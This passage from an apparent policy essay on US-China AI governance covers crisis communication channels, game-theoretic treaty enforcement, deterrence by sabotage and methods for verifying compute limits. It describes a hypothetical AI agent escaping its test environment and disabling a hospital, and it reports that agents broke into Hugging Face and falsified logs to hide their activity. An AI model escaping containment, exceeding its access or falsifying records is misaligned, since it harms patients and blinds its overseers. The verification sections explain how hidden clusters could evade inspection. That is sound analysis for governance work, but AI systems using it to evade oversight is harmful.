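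The channel also needs staff who understand the technology and can answer at any hour. Triolo thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The United States has run a similar operation since 1988, when the State Department opened a centre to exchange nuclear notifications with Moscow around the clock. Its officers send messages in fixed formats, which saves time and reduces translation mistakes. For AI, the officers would also need authority to call a developer or cloud company at night and get an answer, because without it they could only pass on the question.

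**Protection of secrets** affects whether people use the channel, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on it. A developer will hesitate to report if the details could expose its methods to a Chinese competitor, and a hospital's description of its weak points could help an attacker. Most urgent messages can leave out both kinds of detail. To stop an intrusion, the other side needs the times, the network addresses, the accounts involved and a contact who can shut the system down, but not the model's weights or training methods. The governments could also agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, so that lawyers have less reason to delay it.

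Finally, each government must accept a **duty to answer**. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI agreement could require an acknowledgement within an hour and a first factual reply within, say, six. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a model. After an accident, a state must promptly notify any country that the radioactive release could affect, tell it when and where the accident happened, and answer its requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

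### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is training an agent to find software flaws. At midnight in Chengdu, the agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital there. Nobody told it to harm patients, but its activity overloads the server that stores their scans. By three in the morning the hospital is turning ambulances away.

With the channel as vague as it is now, Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia within hours but could not tell whether they were looking at an accident, a criminal gang or an American military operation. Washington might know nothing, because the company might realistically not have noticed either. VOA describes how nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's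 own report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

In such cases the victim's government will often make the first call. The duty to answer then matters more than the duty to warn.

With all the parts in place, China's duty officer calls at four and sends the network addresses and times, but no patient records. The American officer acknowledges the message and contacts the cloud company, which identifies its customer. The developer stops the agent at seven. The United States then sends a list of the machines the agent reached and the passwords it obtained, and the hospital's engineers use it to close the compromised accounts and restore the server. If patients have died, or other hospitals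 begin to fail, senior officials join the call. A fuller written report follows within days.

China would still have no proof that the intrusion was an accident. An intelligence agency could attack a hospital's network, wait for the call and blame a runaway AI agent. But Chinese engineers could check whether the traffic stopped when Washington said it had, and whether the list matched what they found on their own machines. If a government kept reporting accidents that served its interests, others would soon stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

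The channel would work less well if the model were open. If an unknown group in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to enter a hospital network in Ohio, Beijing could answer immediately and truthfully, but the developer could not switch off the group's copy or identify who was running it. The developer could still help by explaining how the model behaves and how to detect it. The two governments would have to decide in advance whether a country owes that help for every model its companies have released, or only for those the companies still control.

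## What makes an agreement enforceable

No court could order Beijing to answer an American call on the new incident channel. Whether it answers depends on what it would lose by staying silent, which depends only partly on the legal status of its promise. An agreement can be binding, enforceable or self-enforcing without being either of the other two.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was binding, but nobody enforced it and its signatories could gain by cheating. The treaty allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom note in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced.

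G42's promise in late 2023 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms was enforceable because the US government could respond to a breach by refusing chip licences. As far as outsiders know, the promise created no legal duty, and G42 had little reason to keep it other than American pressure.

The Internet's technical standards are self-enforcing. No general law requires companies to use them, but a network with its own private standard could not exchange data with the rest of the world.

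Limits on AI are harder to sustain than technical standards, because a state may get ahead by breaking a limit that its rival keeps.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states agree to limit the size of their training runs. In each period, each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. A state that cheats alone gets T = 5, and its rival gets 0. If they play only once, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

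Repetition can change the result. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. Suppose also that each state complies until it sees the other cheat, and then cheats for ever. A state that always complies can expect:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later period:

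T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Compliance is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5, which means each state has to value the next period at least half as much as the present.

This assumes that the victim responds after one period. If cheating goes unseen for k periods, the cheater collects T in all of them, and the condition becomes:

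δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If k is four periods, δ⁴ must reach 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. Better monitoring makes an agreement easier to keep by reducing k. But k also includes the time a government takes to respond once it knows of a violation. According to Downs and colleagues' sources, American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking the naval treaty, and domestic politics kept them from responding.

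Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition in continuous time. The yearly discount rate multiplied by the detection lag in years must not exceed the natural logarithm of (T − P) / (T − R), which is about 0.69 here. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a party would still do better by complying even if cheating went undetected for almost seven years.

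Besides impatience, the parties have reason to discount the future because the agreement might collapse anyway or one side might gain a decisive lead. If those risks added 25 percentage points to the discount rate, the longest tolerable lag would fall to about two years.

The condition must hold for both states, so enforceability depends on the state with the worse bargain. If a state gets only 2 from mutual compliance, it needs a δ of 0.75, or about 0.93 with a four-period lag. Fearon concludes that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, especially when the disadvantaged state could manage well without an agreement. A limit that preserved the American lead in compute would be harder to enforce because China would get the worse bargain.

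Permanent punishment is also a crude response when accidents can look like breaches. A government that ended an agreement for ever because of one runaway AI agent would lose all the agreement's later benefits. Shorter punishments let cooperation resume after a mistake but support only modest promises. In Downs and colleagues' model of two countries whose tariffs start at 100 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

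### Who would impose the penalties

A threatened penalty deters a breach only if someone is willing to carry it out. Most penalties also cost the party that imposes them.

| Penalty | Target | Who must act | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | State | The exporting government, and others whose firms could fill the gap | Lost sales, and a customer with more reason to build its own |
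| Trade measures | State | Governments that trade with the target | Higher prices at home and possible retaliation |
| Matching the breach | State | The other party | The restraint it wanted from the agreement |
| Fines | Company | A regulator or court | Investigators, lawyers and years of appeals |
| Refusing or withdrawing a licence | Company | The licensing agency | Lost investment, exports or access to a useful product |
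| Loss of government contracts | Company | Public buyers | A supplier they may find hard to replace |
| Liability | Company | Injured people and the courts | Litigation, paid for mostly by the victims |

The United States can cut off chips faster than it can take almost any other measure on the list, because it only has to refuse a licence. When it stopped H20 exports to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The threat weakens with use, because Washington already withholds its best chips from China and so has fewer left to take away if China breaks a safety agreement.

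Trade measures invite retaliation. China answered American tariffs in April 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth magnets, and Ford had to briefly halt production at a Chicago factory. Governments use such measures anyway. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, the world trade system of the time, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite.

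Even a strong enforcement system can fail if a powerful member stops supporting it. Under the GATT, an accused country could block a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT in 1995, made approval of retaliation almost automatic. But the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now delay any authorised retaliation indefinitely by appealing.

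Retaliating in kind works better in tariff disputes than in AI safety agreements. If China trained a dangerous model in breach of a limit, the United States would add a second danger by training one too. If one government stopped reporting incidents, the other could stop too, but then hospitals in both countries would no longer receive warnings. A state is therefore more likely to retaliate through trade or chip supplies, where it can hurt the other side without abandoning its own precautions.

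Governments have more direct power over companies, although a fine may still be too small or too unlikely to deter them. A company that could be fined €1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act, but sees only a one-in-five chance of paying, faces an expected cost of €300 million. It might accept that to release an important model months earlier. Liability isn't capped as these fines are, but it applies only after the harm, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Public buyers can act sooner by cancelling contracts, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the American military wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the company's models.

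Oil tanker rules show how much the choice of penalty matters. For decades, tankers routinely broke international limits on discharging oil at sea. A 1978 agreement instead required special ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Each day in port cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. A study that Downs and colleagues discuss found that compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could check a certificate much more easily than they could catch a ship dumping oil at night.

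A similar rule for AI could require cloud companies to see proof of a safety audit before renting out a large cluster. A developer without that proof would lose computing time at once, with no need for a court ruling. But the provider would lose a customer, so a government would have to penalise providers that rented to developers without proof.

Governments may also hesitate to punish their own companies. A state that sees AI as a race would be reluctant to suspend its leading developer, even if the developer puts the state in breach of an agreement.

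### Whether states break promises on purpose

Penalties matter less if most breaches are unintended. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials follow established rules because reconsidering every decision takes time and money. States also spend years shaping treaties to suit their interests, and they generally accept that the law binds them. On this view, most departures come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to make the social and economic changes a treaty requires.

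The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how unclear wording can leave alleged violations open to dispute. It required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes accept that Krasnoyarsk was a clear violation, but they consider the other breaches alleged by the United States debatable.

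A state may fail to keep an agreement because it lacks the capacity to do so. Governments sign treaties to cut sulphur dioxide, but power companies and drivers cause the pollution, so a state needs laws, inspectors and technical knowledge to deliver the cuts it has promised. Agreements on AI pose the same difficulty because private developers do most of the work. Without its own means of detection, the American government could hardly have reported OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack before the company noticed.

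Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules, technical help, openness and ways to settle disputes. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Downs and colleagues reply that high compliance may only show that states promise very little. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less and still make few mistakes, but may have chosen easier music. Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

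The main evidence comes from arms control and trade. The 1979 SALT II treaty reduced the number of launchers, but each side could comply while increasing its total of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties as they gradually accepted deeper commitments.

Some treaties fit this theory badly. The START agreement cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40 per cent without any special system of penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union's collapse had changed what the parties wanted, so the agreement may have been shallower than it looked. They could be right, but someone could explain away almost any deep treaty that succeeded without enforcement in the same way. Chayes and Chayes concede that no statistic could prove their own assumption about compliance either.

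The management approach fits the current agreements between the United States and China well. Clear definitions and more technical staff would help the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding more than a threat of sanctions would. A limit on training would be different, because a state would have to give up something it badly wanted. Even perfect compliance with today's vague promises would be weak evidence that either country would keep such a limit.

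### The Montreal Protocol as a test

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined penalties with practical help. It limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members that did not meet its limits. They later also banned CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

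The import ban was believable because it cost members little. Their manufacturers gained when competitors lost access to the market, whereas a government that withholds AI chips hurts its own exporters. The ban also became stronger as more countries joined, since non-members had fewer places to buy and sell. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow in 1996. They cited research suggesting that polluters were prepared to make the cuts anyway, and noted that most of the reductions came before the protocol was ratified. Their criticism is fair for the original target, a 50 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s. But in 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards. Trade penalties, funding and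 cheaper substitutes all encouraged countries to take part, so nobody can credit the trade measures alone.

A later breach supports Chayes and Chayes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Other members did not have to cut off trade, because the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting a few foam factories, but it might defend a leading AI developer much harder.

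In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a form of market exclusion for AI in which leading states and companies would create an "AI cartel" that sets standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. Companies would join to win government business and avoid losing access to valuable markets.

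Exclusion would probably work on a cloud company in a smaller country, because the company needs American chips and foreign customers. It would work less well on the two main rivals, since nobody could easily deny American chips to the United States, and China is building its own supply. A developer cut off from computing power would also have a strong reason to turn to smugglers, because it has no substitute comparable to the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

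### Better enforcement can delay agreement

States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon models this bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out for the version it prefers. The delay hurts both, and eventually one gives in. If the agreement will last a long time, getting its preferred version is worth more to each side, so each has more reason to hold out.

In one of his examples, winning the better terms is worth 1 unit a year, and each state loses 5 units a year without an agreement. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average wait in the slowest outcome is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is 63 per cent. The average wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so if the states are more patient and discount the future by only 5 per cent a year, it doubles to two years and the chance of agreement in the first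 year falls to 39 per cent. But their patience would make the agreement easier to enforce once they had signed it.

Negotiations over a lasting limit on compute would be prone to this kind of stalemate. An equal ceiling for both countries would require the United States to give up much of its present advantage, while a ceiling proportional to each country's existing computing power would lock China into second place. Each government would have reason to wait for better terms, even if both preferred either version to no limit.

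The two countries could begin with an agreement for a year or two, so that each would lose less by accepting poor terms. But a state that expects the agreement to end soon also has less to lose by cheating. Compromise offers might shorten the delay too, but Fearon's model allows only two possible agreements, and he acknowledges that the theory gives no clear prediction when the parties can choose from many.

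He also expects governments that see no way to enforce an agreement to settle for vague commitments, or to talk about how to make enforcement possible. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen fit this description, although the two governments may have been at an early stage.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. Without verification, they argue, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

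The attacks could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. A large project would be hard to hide or protect, since satellites could see its buildings. Iran's strikes on Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates have shown that data centres are vulnerable.

In the game above, such a threat would reduce the value of cheating. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the cheater with nothing. If sabotage has more than a 40 per cent chance of success, the expected payoff from cheating falls from 5 to less than 3, so compliance is better even for a state that cares only about the present. But the threat works only if the rival discovers the project in time and is willing to attack it.

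*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, and says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to attack. Its examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. These are weak precedents for deterrence. The attacks may have caused delays, but Iran kept enriching uranium and North Korea built nuclear weapons. China would also be far more able to retaliate than either country.

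*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because it could slow both sides. But it warns that better surveillance and cybersecurity could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving states with only the threat of missile strikes, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A country might also rush to strengthen its defences before its rival could attack, which would give the rival a reason to strike early.

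Another difficulty is that sabotage can be secret. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller examines how a state could prevent attacks on its AI projects. Threatening retaliation works poorly when the victim cannot tell who attacked. Secrecy therefore helps the saboteur avoid punishment, but it also weakens MAIM as a warning, because a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary technical failure and start again. Open sabotage would be a clearer warning, but it would carry a greater risk of war.

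In the same collection, Fearon questions whether states would need to attack at all. He doubts that advanced AI would let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. A country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might still bomb a data centre.

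MAIM also leaves open which projects would justify an attack. The same cluster can train a model for scientists or for an army, and a developer can spread its work over several sites. A written agreement could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by setting a size limit and giving the suspected state a chance to explain first. States that rely on the threat of sabotage would still have good reason to negotiate.

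## How compliance can be verified

A limit on the size of AI projects can prevent a mistaken attack only if each state can tell whether the other is complying. Verifying most proposed limits on AI involves finding out where the AI chips are and what they are computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that verification focuses on chips because they take up space, use electricity, and are harder to copy than data or algorithms. Models are harder to check because even their developers cannot reliably explain how they work inside.

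Checking a declared data centre is easier than finding an undeclared one. Inspectors know where a declared site is and can ask for access, records and explanations, whereas an undeclared site could be anywhere and its owner has no reason to help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for policing AI agreements and finds that they focus more on chips already under supervision than on hidden ones. It predicts that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of a verification system to fail as agreements try to cover smaller clusters.

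### Counting and locating chips

A chip register lists the AI chips that an agreement covers, with their serial numbers, owners and locations. New chips are fairly easy to register because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones and inspectors could follow them from the factory. Chips already in use are harder to register. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, investigators using public information traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further research could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. An owner may have dozens of data centres, so the register also needs an address for each chip.

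Location checks could test those addresses remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, allowing for the round trip. Using several servers narrows the area. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network could have delayed it.

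A timed location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the chip has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the result. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timed location checks as novel but not invasive. It also lists a more established alternative, in which an auditor directs a live video tour of the data centre. Governments could test both methods while enforcing export controls, which already require customer checks, before a treaty depends on them.

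### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, examine the cables and install cameras that show whether anyone removes equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready to use. But inspections need a lot of staff, and a visit shows only what is there that day. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

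Stricter audits would involve visiting at short notice, monitoring continuously for deception, and taking some chips apart to test them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judge that this level of assurance is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors need records they can test to determine how chips have been used. In one approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator logs each job and the chip time it used, then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a banned training run.

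Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre has 10,000 chips as fast as an H100, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of that size would take:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

That is 8 per cent of a year, so the operator would have to account for at least 92 per cent of its annual chip time. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take less than three days, and the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent. An operator with a larger data centre could therefore hide a violation in a smaller gap in its records.

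The operator could write false records, so inspectors need a way to test them. As each job runs, the data centre can produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the job's data. The string does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if the operator changes the data later. Inspectors can then choose jobs at random and have a trusted computer repeat them. If 1 per cent of the recorded jobs are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An operator might hide a large run in very few jobs, so inspectors would need to check the biggest jobs more often.

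The two sides would also have to agree on a computer for repeating the work. It would handle secret code and data, and each side would fear that the other could read them. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Devices on network links could make false records easier to detect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match this traffic. The design does not cover undeclared computers whose traffic does not pass through the equipment.

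Network equipment can also limit what chips can be used for. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a question sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other and very slow connections to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see code, and the equipment would require only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would become less useful if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

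Opinions differ more about building verification into the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more doubtful about new features inside the chip. Such features might require Nvidia and Huawei to cooperate, and a rival could suspect a hidden function because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices on the network, which might take as little as several months to develop and which manufacturers could make with older, simpler technology while both sides watched.

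### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can search a country without its permission. They detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this happens:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant or cooling towers, unusual for so small a building | Good, unless someone hides the site |
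| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Much poorer |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive to find |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single test. Software by the researcher Joshua Clymer detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But chips are becoming more efficient, so a site below 10 megawatts will be able to hold more and more computing power.

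Electricity records can show which buildings use a large, steady supply of power. AI data centres fit this pattern, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Investigators can therefore use the records to decide where to look more closely. They also need help from the electricity company, which a government with a secret project is unlikely to allow.

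If the owner tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The best evidence of a hidden cluster may come from someone who works there.

Whistleblowers can report things that satellites cannot detect, such as the purpose of a training run or a falsified record. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, and governments could set them up without new technology. Employees need strong protection because exposing a secret state project could put them in prison, and their families may be at risk too. Even with protection, a lack of reports is only weak evidence of compliance, since staff may stay silent out of loyalty or fear. Harack and colleagues therefore advise against relying on personnel alone.

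### What a 1 per cent error could hide

Suppose a register ought to contain 10 million H100-class chips but 1 per cent of them are missing. Those 100,000 chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, could together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹

The chips missing from the register would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. In a year they could perform more than thirty times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A register that is 99 per cent complete could therefore miss enough chips for a frontier project, so the number of missing chips matters, not the percentage.

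A gap of 100,000 chips in the records could arise without any cheating. A company might throw away broken chips without recording it, or two companies might both report the same delivery. But the other side would see only that the chips were missing, and it might suspect cheating.

The missing chips would be much less useful if they were scattered. A single site with all 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts and be hard to hide. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find, but linking them for one training run would normally be less efficient. The real gap is larger than in this example. A million unaccounted-for chips would be about 5 per cent of the world's total.

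### How much the main studies agree

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume conditions that make verification difficult. In their scenario, training across many small data centres works almost as well as training in one large one, and new methods quickly reduce the compute that developers need. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work that treaties have to cover. The researchers still conclude that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years.

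According to one assessment, how well states can verify compliance depends on the type of agreement. They can already verify projects that pool resources, because the members run these together. They can also verify some chip transfers, if the supplier accepts the risk of later misuse. Systems for detecting AI emergencies might become verifiable within five years. The prospects for detailed rules on AI weapons remain poor because of technical limits and military secrecy, so the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions would probably be among the hardest promises to check.

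Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement, but that any government that cheats will have the resources of a powerful state. They warn that the vast majority of the methods they examine need years of research before they can be used. They are still hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. A government that let foreign inspectors stay in its data centres could prove a good deal about its compliance today, even without special chips.

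The UN brief discusses a more modest starting point, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check that it had done so before supplying the machines. This needs little new technology, but a government could order its own cloud companies to conceal a project. The brief reports that experts disagree completely about verification built into hardware. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic view is that it will never work between states.

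These studies share contributors. Aaron Scher is an author of both the Oxford report and the survey of mechanisms, and he, Ben Harack and Robert Trager took part in the expert discussion that informed the UN brief. Their shared confidence in controlling chips is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate groups would be. The studies describe designs and estimates, and rival governments have not yet shown that such a system works in practice.

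### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts many of these methods into a complete draft treaty. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect it to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

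The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Many models trained above the 10²⁴ limit already exist, and people have downloaded copies of some of them. The treaty lets people keep using these models but limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

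Within 120 days, each country must place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely if the chips have to be moved. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on optimistic assumptions about their speed. Breaking the ban with one small undeclared cluster would therefore be impractical, though someone could try to combine several.

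A cluster of that size is also more than 600 times smaller than the data centres that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues propose that each government search its own territory using the police, sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. They concede that this may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the search.

At declared sites, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP, and they can check its code and data. If they cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power much more easily than they can interpret its calculations.

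For suspected secret sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must agree unanimously to each one, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

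The treaty also restricts research, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute. The restrictions cover new ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, can continue if it does not advance general abilities. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring plausible. They acknowledge that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

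The authors are open about the costs:

- The world would give up useful AI abilities.
- The controls could help authoritarian governments.
- The United States would lose its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would suffer.

Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that developers can solve the safety problems as they go, could reasonably reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for it. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, they present the treaty as a way to carry out the prohibition on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people called for in a public statement in late 2025.

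### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors must see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but what they see may help a rival to attack it. For example, inspections may reveal other military capabilities or targets (Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*). This risk could prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

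A state needs a minimum amount of information before it will trust its rival, and the rival can reveal only so much without endangering itself. If the rival can safely reveal that minimum, the two can find an acceptable level of inspection. Otherwise they cannot, even if both would be better off with the limit. Stronger inspection lets a state discover cheating sooner, but only if the other side admits the inspectors.

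AI inspections could reveal several kinds of secret. Training code might help a competitor catch up, and records of how a military model is used could show what its owner is planning. A register of data centres would also give attackers a list of targets, which matters more now that Iran has attacked some.

Several proposed techniques are meant to let inspectors verify compliance without seeing secret information. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, lets two parties check a program and then run it on data that each keeps private. One side could supply a model and the other a set of secret tests, and both would learn only the score. The UN brief warns that a powerful state would probably have some way to break this protection.

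Harack and colleagues propose adding a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A country would bring its training records there, and a computer would use the earlier commitments to confirm that the records were genuine, then report only whether the work had followed the rules. States could also delay checks until the information was less sensitive, or keep AI chips away from secret military equipment so that inspectors would not need to go near it. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, although other countries might see this as unfair.

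These measures reduce *m* by letting inspectors rely less on the underlying data. They work best for computing at declared sites. They would not hide how many chips a country has, and they would be little help when one state suspects another of running a secret cluster inside a military base. To disprove this, the accused state might have to show foreign inspectors a building that has nothing to do with AI.

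### Missile factories and biological laboratories

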